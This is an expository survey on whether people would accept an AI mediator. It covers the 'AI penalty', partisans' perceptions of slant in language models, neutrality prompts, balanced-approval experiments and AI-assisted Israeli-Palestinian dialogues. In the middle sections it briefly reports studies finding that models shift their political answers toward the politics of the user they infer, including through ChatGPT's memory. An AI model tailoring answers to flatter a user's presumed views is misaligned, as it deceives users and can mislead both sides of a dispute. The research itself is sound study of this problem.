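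Readers preferred their own side's outlets, and rated news attributed to AI as negatively as news from the other side, on both trust and willingness to read. The researchers had expected AI to rank between the two. The result held for polarizing and non-polarizing topics, and regardless of people's attitudes to AI. "AI News" had no reputation, while the other outlets were household names, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the result. People asked to let an unknown AI product into their dispute would be in much the same position.

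An AI label may therefore lower suspicion of bias in some settings, but not reliably. Studies may disagree partly because they ask different questions. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025), an experiment on political news, people saw AI journalists as less biased than human ones, yet liked and trusted the human journalists more. Studies could thus reach opposite conclusions about AI depending on whether they ask about bias or trust.

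### The AI penalty

Researchers use the term "AI penalty" for a fall in people's willingness or ratings when they learn that an AI does a task. The clearest evidence on joining a discussion comes from a February 2025 survey of 1,850 people in Germany, chosen to match the adult population (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*). Each person read descriptions of six tasks in running a public deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers randomly assigned three of the six to an AI and three to a human. After each description, people said how interested they would be in taking part and rated the process on five statements, including whether it would be fair and whether people like them would struggle to make their voices heard.

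When an AI did the task, interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower on a seven-point scale, and the quality rating was 0.29 points lower. Both differences are small, at about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. An organiser could probably still recruit enough participants, but some of those who declined would be people who distrust AI.

The penalty also varied by task. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, people objected to AI particularly for summarising, for highlighting and structuring arguments, and for aggregating opinions, but they minded an AI checking facts no more than a human. This is a problem for AI mediators, because much of their work is summarising and structuring what people have said. Yet the professional mediators whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed asked for help with this kind of work. Professionals may see listing the issues as clerical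 work, while members of the public may worry that a machine will misunderstand them or leave them out.

The penalty on interest in taking part varied widely with people's attitudes to AI. It was an estimated 0.47 points or so for people whose sense of AI's risks was one standard deviation above average, and about 0.13 for those one standard deviation below. It was also smaller for people who saw more benefits in AI, or who found it easier to imagine an AI with a personality or morals. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that this could create a new divide in who takes part, one that doesn't follow the usual lines of education or income.

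This divide is a danger for a mediator because it might coincide with the dispute. If a software company and a union are arguing about automation, the union's members may well be more worried about AI than the company's managers. A small average penalty could then come almost entirely from one side.

In Germany, people who thought AI risky were the ones most put off by it. Oddly, if the attitude groups in the study of the article on guns are labelled correctly, people with negative attitudes to AI were the ones who saw less bias when the article was attributed to an AI. This contrast may mean little, because the studies used different scales in different countries, more than two years apart. The two findings are also compatible, since a person can think that an AI has no stake in gun policy and still not want to tell it their views.

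People in the German survey only read about AI-run deliberation, whereas participants in the Habermas Machine experiments used an AI mediator and often preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that experience might make people more favourable, which seems reasonable, but they also point out that most people deciding whether to join will have no experience. A trial session on a harmless topic might therefore make people more willing to join, though none of these experiments tested one.

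### When the AI is the one making contact

The same two researchers, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), ran a second experiment, on political campaigns, and the results were less simple. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, they surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom in February and March 2026. Each person named an issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that held a different position on it and wanted to discuss it with them. The description said whether they would talk to a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether the purpose was to inform or to persuade.

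| Effect of an AI chatbot in place of a human campaigner (points on a seven-point scale) | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in taking part | 0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Perceived threat to one's freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Intention to avoid campaign contact in future | +0.38 | +0.50 |
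| Negative view of the organisation responsible | +0.55 | +0.48 |

American and British respondents disapproved of the AI on five of the six measures but were still just as interested in taking part, whereas in Germany interest had fallen too. The difference may come from the design, since each German respondent rated tasks done by both humans and AI, which invites comparison, while each American and British respondent read a single description. It may also come from the activities, since people may join a deliberation to be heard by other people but not expect that from a campaign.

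A party could likewise agree to an AI mediator while thinking it improper to use one. The session could then start, but the court or company that chose the AI might later be trusted less. The party would also have an objection ready if they disliked the result.

The experiment separated people's objection to being persuaded from their objection to the use of AI. An attempt to persuade increased the sense of a threat to one's freedom by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in the United Kingdom, several times the effect of using an AI. But using an AI had a larger effect than attempting to persuade on how strongly people agreed that this is not how campaigns should operate. An AI mediator that avoids pushing either side toward a view would therefore avoid much of the objection to persuasion, but would still face the full objection to AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected the penalty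 for persuasion by an AI to exceed the sum of the two separate penalties, but they found no sign of this in either country. In the United Kingdom, adding an AI to an attempt at persuasion made less difference on some measures than adding it to an offer of information.

Two results concern people who are hard to bring into conversation with opponents. In Britain, interest in the AI relative to the human campaigner was higher among people who usually avoid talking about politics than among those who don't. The American result pointed the same way but was not quite significant. An AI might therefore attract some people who would never sit down with a human mediator, perhaps because talking to it is less embarrassing. But in the United States, people with colder feelings toward their opponents showed a larger AI penalty on four of the six measures. Since the AI in this study represented an opposing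 campaign, they may have been reacting partly to the campaign, and a third party's AI might do better with them.

### Why an unbiased source can be unwelcome

A lack of bias is only one of the things people want from a third party. Few divorcing parents would let a coin toss decide where their children live, even though it would be unbiased. People may also want the third party to understand what matters to them and to be accountable for its mistakes.

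The machine heuristic strengthens the first of these but weakens the others. People reason that a machine has no motives, so it can't be against them, but it also can't sympathise with them or be ashamed of treating them badly. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite research in which people who learn they are dealing with a machine expect it to be impersonal and cold, even when its words are indistinguishable from a person's. They propose that a human campaigner is more acceptable partly because a human can be held to account for what they say.

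This fits research on procedural justice, which finds that people value being heard as well as being treated even-handedly. It also suggests why the same label can do well in studies of news and badly in studies of participation. Readers mostly want a news article to be accurate and fair, while people in a dispute also need the mediator to listen to them. The news results therefore probably overstate how much the label "AI" would help a mediator, and the penalty found in studies of deliberation is the better guide to how people would react when deciding whether to take part.

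The explanation is still partly a guess, because none of these experiments measured in the same people perceived bias, the sense of being heard, and willingness to enter mediation. A direct test would describe one mediation service to people on both sides of a real dispute, vary only whether they are told the mediator is an AI, and ask about all three.

### Saying that the AI belongs to the other side

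The machine heuristic depends on people seeing machines as neutral, which is becoming less safe to assume in the United States. President Trump has called AI "woke" and in July 2025 issued an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has said that training data gives AI a left-wing bias. Prominent Democrats have warned that AI reproduces prejudices about race and sex. AI companies and their executives have become large political donors, and by February 2026 a "QuitGPT" campaign on the left was urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

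DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, give this history as the reason for their experiment, which they ran in December 2025 and January 2026. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one such belief with ChatGPT over three rounds of messages. ChatGPT had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without inventing evidence.

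Before the conversation, people read one of four things:

- Nothing about bias, only a waiting screen.
- A general caution that no AI system can be perfectly neutral on every topic.
- A warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party. Republicans read that it contained a lot of material from mainstream media, academics and progressive websites, and Democrats that it contained a lot from cable news, X and conservative websites.
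- A slightly firmer version of that warning, together with facts about Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

With no warning, people's agreement with their original belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the warning about training data, which is 23 percent less, and by 0.86 points after the version that added Altman, which is 28 percent less. Without a warning, 34.4 percent of people gave up their belief completely, compared with 22.1 percent after the strongest warning.

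ChatGPT therefore kept most of its influence even when people had just read that it was biased against them. Most of the loss came from the claim about training data, and the facts about Altman added little. People may have seen the training data as a reason to expect biased answers, and a chief executive's donations as a less direct sign of what the product will write.

The facts about Altman were true in both versions. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect President Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticised the Democratic Party. An opponent of an AI mediator could therefore make its maker look partisan to both sides by telling each side different true facts. A court or community centre that builds its mediator on a commercial model faces this problem even if its own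 record is impartial.

Both Democrats and Republicans reacted to the warning. The effect looked somewhat larger among Democrats, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The effect was not significantly larger among strong partisans or people who especially disliked the other party. Republicans who read no warning were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, so an AI mediator may start at a disadvantage with one side before anyone criticizes it.

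### How people behaved after the warning

When the strongest warning gave people a reason to distrust the model, they wrote more and argued back more. There was little sign that they became more dismissive or withdrew. To measure how argumentative and dismissive people were, DiGiuseppe and Robison had another language model compare the conversations in pairs, judging each trait in a separate round, and turned the results into scores for each person.

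Although arguing back makes persuasion harder, it may help a mediator, because a party who objects to a summary tells the mediator what is wrong with it. Members of the Habermas Machine groups preferred the statements that had taken their criticisms into account. A suspicious party who stays and argues is much easier to help than one who says nothing and refuses to sign at the end. But this conversation lasted only three rounds, so it doesn't show whether people would keep arguing through a long and painful dispute.

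The loss of persuasive power itself would hurt a mediator mainly when it advises one side to concede.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also asked people how likely they were to use ChatGPT again to challenge their opinions. The strongest warning lowered this likelihood by 0.20 standard deviations and general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10. The likelihood measure comes closest to later use, but it is still an intention to consult a chatbot alone, without an opponent.

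### What happened when the warning named no side

Of the messages tested in these experiments, the general caution is the closest to what a candid developer would say. People were told that the system was designed to give balanced answers but could not be neutral on everything, that companies try to reduce bias with limited success, and that they should treat its answers as helpful but not definitive. The caution had no detectable effect on persuasion, with an estimated loss of 0.03 points on the scale from 0 to 4. The two warnings that named a side reduced persuasion significantly more than the caution did.

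The estimate's margin of error allows for a loss of up to about 0.2 points, or a sixth of ChatGPT's usual effect. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that a general admission of imperfection does as much damage as the strongest accusation of partisanship. The experiment gives little support to developers who keep quiet about bias for fear that any admission would frighten people away.

The caution was mild, though. It mixed its admission with reassurance about the companies' efforts, and it would surprise few people. If a developer's tests found that a model leaned left on immigration, a disclosure of that result would be much more specific, and to a conservative it would sound more like the warning about training data. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that such a disclosure would make the model less acceptable to conservatives.

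This experiment doesn't show how a warning would affect the side the model supposedly favours, because everyone who read a warning that specified the direction of bias was told that ChatGPT leaned against them. A public warning would reach both sides. The supposedly favoured side might trust the model more, as pro-Israeli participants in the Jerusalem experiment trusted a pro-Israeli third party, or might worry that the other side would now refuse to take part. Either reaction would affect whether both sides accept the mediator.

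### Chatbots with a party of their own

A developer could also build an AI that openly belongs to one side. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots like this on 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans in September 2025. Each person chose a political issue, wrote down their position, and then discussed it with a chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. Unlike the studies of bylines, this experiment varied what the chatbot said as well as its label.

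Kim and colleagues measured polarization partly as the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other, on scales from 0 to 100. The gap was 47.5 points at the start. Compared with people whose own party's chatbot agreed with them, the gap was 5.3 points smaller among those who talked to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them, mostly because they felt warmer toward that party, and 3.1 points smaller among those whose own party's chatbot disagreed with them, mainly because they felt cooler toward their own party. The researchers conclude that a conversation reduces polarization when it breaks the expected link between a party and an opinion.

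People's positions on the issues did not shift. When the researchers followed up at least four weeks later, the differences in warmth had disappeared. The results also varied by party. Among Republicans, only the agreeing opponent made a significant difference.

These conversations lowered trust in AI. Afterwards, trust was 0.50 points lower among people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them than among those whose own party's chatbot had agreed. Relative to the same comparison group, it was 0.45 points lower when the other party's chatbot had agreed and 0.26 points lower when it had disagreed. The gap was smallest when the other party's chatbot disagreed, as people would expect it to. Kim and colleagues think people doubted the chatbot when its opinion didn't match its party, but they had not planned this analysis in advance. Agreement from their own party's chatbot probably raised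 the comparison group's trust. The study also had no chatbot without a party, so the figures don't show how a party label compares with none.

The lower trust in an agreeing opponent resembles the "Trojan horse" effect that Wittmer and colleagues found. The results for disagreeing chatbots bear on the idea of giving each side its own AI. In the experiments on human mediators, people took bad news better from a mediator aligned with their side, but here alignment helped little. Satisfaction with the conversation fell by 0.80 points on a five-point scale when a chatbot on people's own side disagreed with them and by 0.71 when an opposing chatbot did. People remained more willing to have further political discussions with their own side after it had disagreed with them. But disagreement from a chatbot on their own side was worse for trust in the AI than disagreement from an opponent.

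The comparison with cushioning isn't exact, because a chatbot that disputes someone's view of abortion is doing something different from an adviser who tells someone that an offer is the best they will get. The chatbot also only claimed to share people's political party and had done nothing for them. Someone in a dispute might take bad news better from an AI that had spent an hour helping them prepare their case, because they would have a reason beyond the label to think it was on their side.

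## How partisans judge the slant of what a model writes

When readers rate the same text differently under different labels, the label affects their judgment. To test whether the wording does too, researchers vary it while hiding the source or keeping it the same. Participants in the following experiments rated slant, approval or trust as readers, with no dispute to settle. The results are therefore evidence about perceived neutrality and, less directly, about acceptance of a mediator's statement.

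### Twenty-four unnamed models

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 language models from eight companies questions on 30 political topics. They then had 10,007 Americans compare pairs of answers, without telling them which models wrote them, and collected 180,126 assessments. The researchers asked which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then in which direction, as Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*.

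A model's slant score averages these judgements. In the simplest version, "slanted toward Democrats" counts as −1, "slanted toward Republicans" as +1 and "not slanted" as 0. If, hypothetically, 40 people in 100 saw a Democratic slant, 23 saw a Republican one and 37 saw none, the score would be (23 − 40) / 100 = −0.17. That was the actual score of OpenAI's o3, which respondents saw as leaning left on 27 topics and neutral on three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and respondents saw it as neutral on 21 topics, leaning left on six and leaning right on three. A score near zero can also come from readers who see opposite slants, as viewers of the Beirut coverage did, so a mediator's developer needs a separate score from each side.

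Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven. On 18 of the 30 questions, members of both parties thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. In this first wave, published in May 2025, OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second largest.

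The most informative result is that Democrats saw a left-wing slant in the answers. If the answers had been balanced and only the hostile media effect had shaped their judgments, Democrats should have seen a slant towards Republicans. Their actual judgment is hard to explain unless something in the text favoured the left.

The gap between the parties may come more from the readers than from the text. In the experiment reported in *Political bias indicators and perceptions of news*, conservatives saw more bias in articles considered politically centrist, no matter how the researchers had labelled them. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that Republicans are also more likely to suspect ChatGPT before anyone warns them about it.

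One question was whether the United States should abolish or keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition promotes fairness and leaves room for a second chance. The answer mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and readers thought it leaned left. They judged an answer from Gemini neutral and one from Amazon's Nova fairly right-leaning.

Questions that test a model's political slant can invite it to pick a side, which a mediator summarising two positions doesn't have to do. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that the left-wing lean in many earlier studies may come partly from tests that force a choice and rule out a balanced answer. The model it tested gave balanced answers to all 84 open-ended prompts. A slant in a model's answers to political questions is therefore a reason to test the model before using it as a mediator, but it doesn't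 show that the model's summaries would lean the same way.

### What an instruction to be neutral changes

Westwood and colleagues also told models to take a neutral stance. The new answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful", and readers saw less slant in them. The reduction was largest among Republicans, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. Readers also thought the neutral answers were better, and Republicans reported modestly more interest in using the models in future.

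This evidence is useful for a mediator because the instruction appealed to the side that had trusted the models less. A court or community centre could write such an instruction without retraining the model. But interest in consulting a chatbot again is a much weaker commitment than letting it draft a settlement.

Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers that readers judged unslanted. Partisans may prefer neutrality to flattery, but they may also call an answer unslanted because they like it, and this comparison can't show which judgement came first. An experiment that randomly assigns readers balanced or one-sided texts avoids this problem.

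### Balanced text and the approval of both sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, ran an experiment with 7,434 Americans. They asked five models 200 questions on 20 contested issues, drawn from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry. They also had GPT-5.4 argue for each side and write a balanced version, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Each participant stated a position on four issues and read one answer on each. Participants knew that an AI had written the answers, but not which AI or what instructions it had.

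The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is the midpoint.

| Text | Conservative side of the issue | Liberal side of the issue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no special instructions | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no special instructions | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, no special instructions | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.61 |
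| GPT-5.4 arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced version | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Telling GPT-5.4 to write a balanced answer raised approval among conservatives, the less satisfied side, from 0.60 to 0.68 and lowered it by only 0.03 among liberals. Readers didn't know about the instruction, so the change in approval must come from the text. But the text also became shorter and more orderly in layout, which may have helped.

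Grok's ratings from the two sides were almost equal on average, but on 19 of the 20 issues some other text did better with one side without doing worse with the other. Equal approval can mean that neither side is very pleased. Stray and colleagues therefore look for "maximum equal approval". They first discard any text if another does better with one side and no worse with the other, and then choose the remaining text with the smallest gap between the sides. The balanced version won on 60 percent of the issues. Grok's two ratings were also far apart on some issues, since its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation.

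On average, people approved of the balanced text less than 10 percent less than they approved of a text arguing their own side. The drop was larger on some issues. Approval fell by 26 percent among conservatives on abortion and by 14 percent among liberals on moving money from police to social services. Some people object to hearing the other side at all. One participant disliked the balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought the question did not have two sides.

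Balance affected ratings of fairness even less. People rated a text that argued only their own side as fair about as readily as a balanced one, with a difference of at most 2 percent. If a developer shows a draft to only one side and that side calls it fair, the draft may be balanced or may favour that side.

Approval was lower when the question was emotionally or politically charged, as messages from angry disputants often are. Many people held a mixture of liberal and conservative positions. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty, for example, had little relation to the main divide between left and right. A mediator should therefore identify the sides by asking people about the dispute itself rather than looking up their party.

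### Rankings that change with the date and the test

In the wave of Westwood and colleagues' study that covered models released by late summer 2025, readers judged Grok the most left-leaning of the five major models and only Gemini neutral. Even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five. By spring 2026, in Stray and colleagues' data, Grok had no overall lean and Gemini had a liberal one. The two studies used different questions and ratings as well as different model versions.

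In June 2026, the *Washington Post* classified the arguments in newer models' answers, without asking partisans to judge them. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80 percent of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 percent for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93 percent of the time. A critic objects in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* that a model could mention both sides every time and still choose the left-wing policy whenever asked to choose. This objection matters for mediators who recommend terms as well as summarise positions.

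A model's slant varies with the prompt, even on a single date. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compared neutral prompts made from a fixed template with neutral prompts written from scratch by a language model. The same model's answers were on average 0.48 scale points from neutral with the template prompts and 0.07 with the model-written ones. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that such tests partly measure how a model adapts to the kind of person it infers is asking.

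Ordinary users can get this adaptation too. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people in five states asked ChatGPT the same election questions in the days before the November 2026 midterms. They used their own accounts, with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and off. Two other AI models rated the answers, and by their ratings, turning memory on moved the answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a small and preliminary estimate. The same models found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

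In mediation, even a small adaptation of this kind could deceive both sides. If each party generates the summary from its own user account, each may find it fair because the two versions differ slightly. Both sides need to read the same text, written by a system with no memory of either of them.

### Rewriting one side's news for the other

In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested how much rewording it takes to make a partisan text acceptable to opponents. They took ten opinion headlines and their subheadings from the liberal outlet MSNBC, choosing those conservatives had trusted least in a pilot. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite them in two ways.

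In the first experiment, the model could only replace emotional words with milder ones. In a headline that described an order by President Trump as an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act and a "license to discriminate", it changed "attack" to "criticism" and "license" to "permission". In the second experiment, the model could rephrase whole sentences to suit "a conservative communication style". In its new version, Trump's "recent stance" was "viewed as permitting discrimination".

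Feroz and Kunst also gave o3-mini each participant's age, race, gender and attitudes, and asked it to answer as that person would. The table compares the effects of the rewriting on real and simulated conservatives, in points on seven-point scales.

| Change after rewriting | Milder words: people | Milder words: simulation | New framing: people | New framing: simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived anti-conservative bias | −0.09 (not significant) | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
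| Trustworthiness | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| "Tells the whole story" | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Openness to the perspective | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

Milder wording had no measurable effect on the 176 conservatives in the first experiment, but the new framing had the intended effect on all four measures among the 176 in the second. Feroz and Kunst had worried that the reframed headlines would put off liberals, who might find them watered down, but the 172 liberals also trusted them slightly more. At least for these headlines, wording that one side found more acceptable did not reduce the other side's approval.

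A mediator can't apply the method directly because the prompt adapted liberal opinions to conservative readers, and a joint statement has to suit both sides at once. The researchers also didn't test conservative headlines rewritten for liberals.

The model greatly overestimated its success. It predicted clear improvements from the milder words, but they had no detectable effect on people. In the second experiment, it predicted about two and a half times the real reduction in perceived bias among conservatives, though its estimate for trustworthiness was much closer. Five other OpenAI models also predicted improvements on every measure in the first experiment and overestimated the fall in perceived bias in the second. GPT-5, the newest family in the test, made the largest overestimates on three of the four measures. Three of the older models predicted a liberal backlash that didn't happen.

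The simulations also wrongly predicted the largest effects among people who identified strongly with their political side. Strength of identification made no difference, and the new framing helped most with people who distrusted the media. An AI mediator that tested its drafts on simulated partisans might therefore make only cosmetic changes and predict that both sides would be satisfied. The Habermas Machine's predictions have a better basis because Tessler and colleagues trained it on rankings by real participants, but those participants were not members of hostile camps.

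Asking real people to compare two versions can also mislead. A separate group of conservatives who saw the original and milder wording side by side rated the milder one as less biased, at 59.4 against 63.1 out of 100. But among conservatives in the experiment, who saw only one version of each headline, ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly. Parties to a dispute normally see only one draft too. Westwood and colleagues' paired comparisons may likewise make differences between models more noticeable than they would be in use.

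### When a true statement looks slanted

A separate group of conservatives compared each reframed headline with its original. In 38.1 percent of judgements, they thought the rewriting had added, removed or changed a factual claim, compared with 24 percent for the milder words. The benefits remained when Feroz and Kunst controlled for how similar in meaning readers found the versions. But "is a license to discriminate" and "viewed as permitting discrimination" are different claims, because the second can be true even if the order does not permit discrimination.

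That change improves a statement of opinion, because it tells readers that someone holds the view, but it makes a statement of established fact worse. Suppose a town is divided over a new bus lane. Shopkeepers say it has hurt trade, but tax records show that sales on the street have risen by 3 percent. If a mediator reports the figure, shopkeepers may feel that it has sided with the bus passengers. If it writes that "views differ on the effect on trade", nobody will object, but the shopkeepers will go on negotiating over a loss that the street as a whole didn't suffer.

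A careful mediator and an evasive one can both get low slant scores. Instructing a model to be neutral lowers the score by making its answers more ambivalent, which suits a question about the death penalty but would misrepresent the bus-lane figures. In an extreme example Hall gives from February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society, and it left the individual to decide. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes how an answer can appear unbiased by listing facts on both sides without assessing them.

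The reverse error is to treat every perception of slant as evidence of bias. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, researchers showed Americans false headlines and told them fact-checkers had rated the headlines false. Democrats still thought 25 percent of the headlines that favoured their party were accurate, compared with 11 percent of those that favoured Republicans. Among Republicans, the figures were 32 percent for headlines that favoured their own party and 21 percent for those that favoured Democrats. Most people accepted the correction most of the time, so stating facts is still worthwhile. But a mediator that contradicts a belief one side finds useful should expect some people on that side to see the correction as an attack.

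Westwood et al. and Stray et al. deliberately chose questions about values, which have no objectively correct answer. Letting readers decide what counts as neutral is reasonable for such questions, but the results don't show how partisans would rate a model that correctly tells them they are wrong. Hall suspects that even a just-the-facts tone may seem biased. Stray et al. hope that requiring approval from both sides would discourage falsehoods, because each side would object to misleading arguments from the other. Their experiment didn't test this, and the requirement would fail when both sides believe the same falsehood or one side rejects a true claim.

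They also reject the idea that a neutral AI must leave everyone's opinion unchanged, because such an AI would have to withhold the facts most likely to change someone's mind. A mediator can omit facts more freely than an encyclopedia can, since it doesn't have to rule on everything the parties dispute. The couple and the cleaner in Michigan could have divided the bill without agreeing about the basement door. Omitting a fact is harder to defend when the terms of the agreement depend on it, as they would if the shopkeepers were asking for compensation.

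In that case, the wording can still help. The mediator could write that tax records show a 3 percent rise for the street as a whole, but don't show how individual shops fared. This is accurate, names a source that both sides can check, and doesn't contradict a shopkeeper whose own sales fell. A mediator can err here by claiming more certainty than the evidence allows or by hedging when the evidence is clear, and *Polistemics* (2026), a test of how models convey political information, penalises both. A mediator could also ask the sides to agree on which records to use before anyone looks at them, so that neither side can pick a source because its figures are favourable. Both suggestions are plausible, but these experiments didn't test them.

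Sometimes no accurate wording will satisfy both sides. Leaving out the figure might get the settlement signed, but the shopkeepers could find it in the tax records a month later. They would then have reason to reject the settlement, and to reject the mediator the next time the town needed one.

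## Transparency and control by the parties: a field case and an experiment

The shopkeepers could check the sales figure against the tax records, but they would find it harder to check how an AI mediator used what the two sides told it. Suppose its draft statement on the bus lane leaves out parking. The town could disclose to both sides that an AI wrote the draft. It could also explain how the system works, for example that it gives shopkeepers and bus passengers equal weight, or explain this particular result, for example that the draft omits parking because only one side raised it. These are all forms of transparency, but they don't let the shopkeepers put parking back. For that they need control, meaning the power to correct or reject the draft.

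Disclosure is the easiest of these to test separately. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two randomized trials of a bot that joined ten-minute group discussions about AI in healthcare and raised arguments nobody had mentioned. Some groups knew it only as "Alex" or "Alex (Moderator)". In the second trial, others saw the label "Alex (AI Moderator)" or "Alex (AI Participant)". The bot broadened the discussion even when it was labeled as an AI. In the German survey by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, however, people were less interested in joining a deliberation when an AI helped to run it. Disclosure may therefore deter some participants without making a mediator less useful to those who stay. But the trials measured the range of arguments, and the groups were not opposed sides deciding whether to accept a mediator.

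### The Israeli-Palestinian dialogues

In the best-documented field case, the parties had a good deal of control. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of online dialogues among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from April to July 2024. The researchers ran the dialogues with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil-society organisations. After the attack of 7 October 2023 and the war that followed, trust had weakened even among peacebuilders, and many doubted that a joint dialogue would achieve anything.

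The organisers recognised three sides: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, who might not identify fully with either of the other two. Each side began with a dialogue of its own. The side that went first would have no sign of the others' good faith. Because of the imbalance of power, the organisers asked Israeli Jews to go first.

In these separate dialogues, each side named its "red lines", both what it would not do and what it would not accept from the other side. For example, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had listed talk of deporting Palestinians among the things they would not do. Each side's top three demands roughly matched limits the other had set for itself. The organisers shared these results with both sides before the joint dialogue, which gave each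 some evidence about the other's intentions.

People, not the model, handled the most delicate question of wording. Israeli Jews had ruled out any "justification" of the 7 October attack, and some of the Israeli and Palestinian facilitators who reviewed the list feared that nobody could then discuss its causes. They agreed that "justification" meant claiming the attack was morally right, so explaining what had led to it was still allowed.

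Each dialogue followed the same procedure:

1. Participants answered questions anonymously on Remesh, an online platform, and voted on a sample of one another's answers. An algorithm estimated how they would have voted on the rest.
2. The organisers selected the answers that seemed most likely to win support on every side.
3. A GPT-4 model picked out the separate ideas in those answers and drafted a clear statement of each, with instructions to keep the participants' own words and phrases. Native speakers compared the drafts with the originals, and representatives of all sides had them revised until they judged them fair.
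4. All participants voted on all the final statements. The organisers counted these votes without any AI.

### How the organisers chose statements that bridge the sides

The second step uses bridging-based ranking, which favours statements that people who usually disagree both approve of. The simplest version ranks statements by max-min agreement. If a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s, the statement's score is

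a_min(s) = the smallest value of a(s, G) across all the groups.

The score depends on who counts as a group. Suppose that 90 percent of 60 Israeli Jews, 85 percent of 40 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and 45 percent of 20 Palestinian citizens of Israel agree with a statement. The score is 45 percent. If the organisers had counted the Palestinian citizens of Israel and the Israeli Jews as one group, 63 of its 80 members would have agreed, and the score would have been 79 percent. That score would not have shown that most of the smallest group rejected the statement.

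Dividing people more finely causes a different problem. If the organisers also separate them by age, sex and religion, a single wrong estimate for one small group can sink a good statement. Konya and colleagues therefore added a second method, taken from Community Notes, the feature on X that publishes a note only if people on both sides of politics find it helpful. It predicts person p's vote on statement s as

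μ + i_p + i_s + f_p · f_s.

Here μ is how readily people agree with statements in general, and i_p is how readily this person does. For the last term, the algorithm finds the main line of disagreement in the votes and gives each person and each statement a position on it. If someone on one side is at 1 and someone on the other is at −1, a statement at 0.8 gains 0.8 with the first person and loses 0.8 with the second. The remaining term, i_s, is the support a statement gets regardless of which side people are on. The organisers kept statements with a high i_s and a position near zero, along with those that did well on max-min agreement.

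### Which suspicion each safeguard answered

Konya and colleagues expected participants to suspect that the other side could bias the process, and they designed a check for each way it could do so.

| What a participant might suspect | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| The questions favour the other side | Representatives of each side reviewed the wording of every question and message |
| The AI distorts what people said | Native speakers checked its drafts against participants' own statements |
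| The people checking the AI are biased | Israelis and Palestinians reviewed the drafts and results jointly, and the mostly American and British technical team included both |
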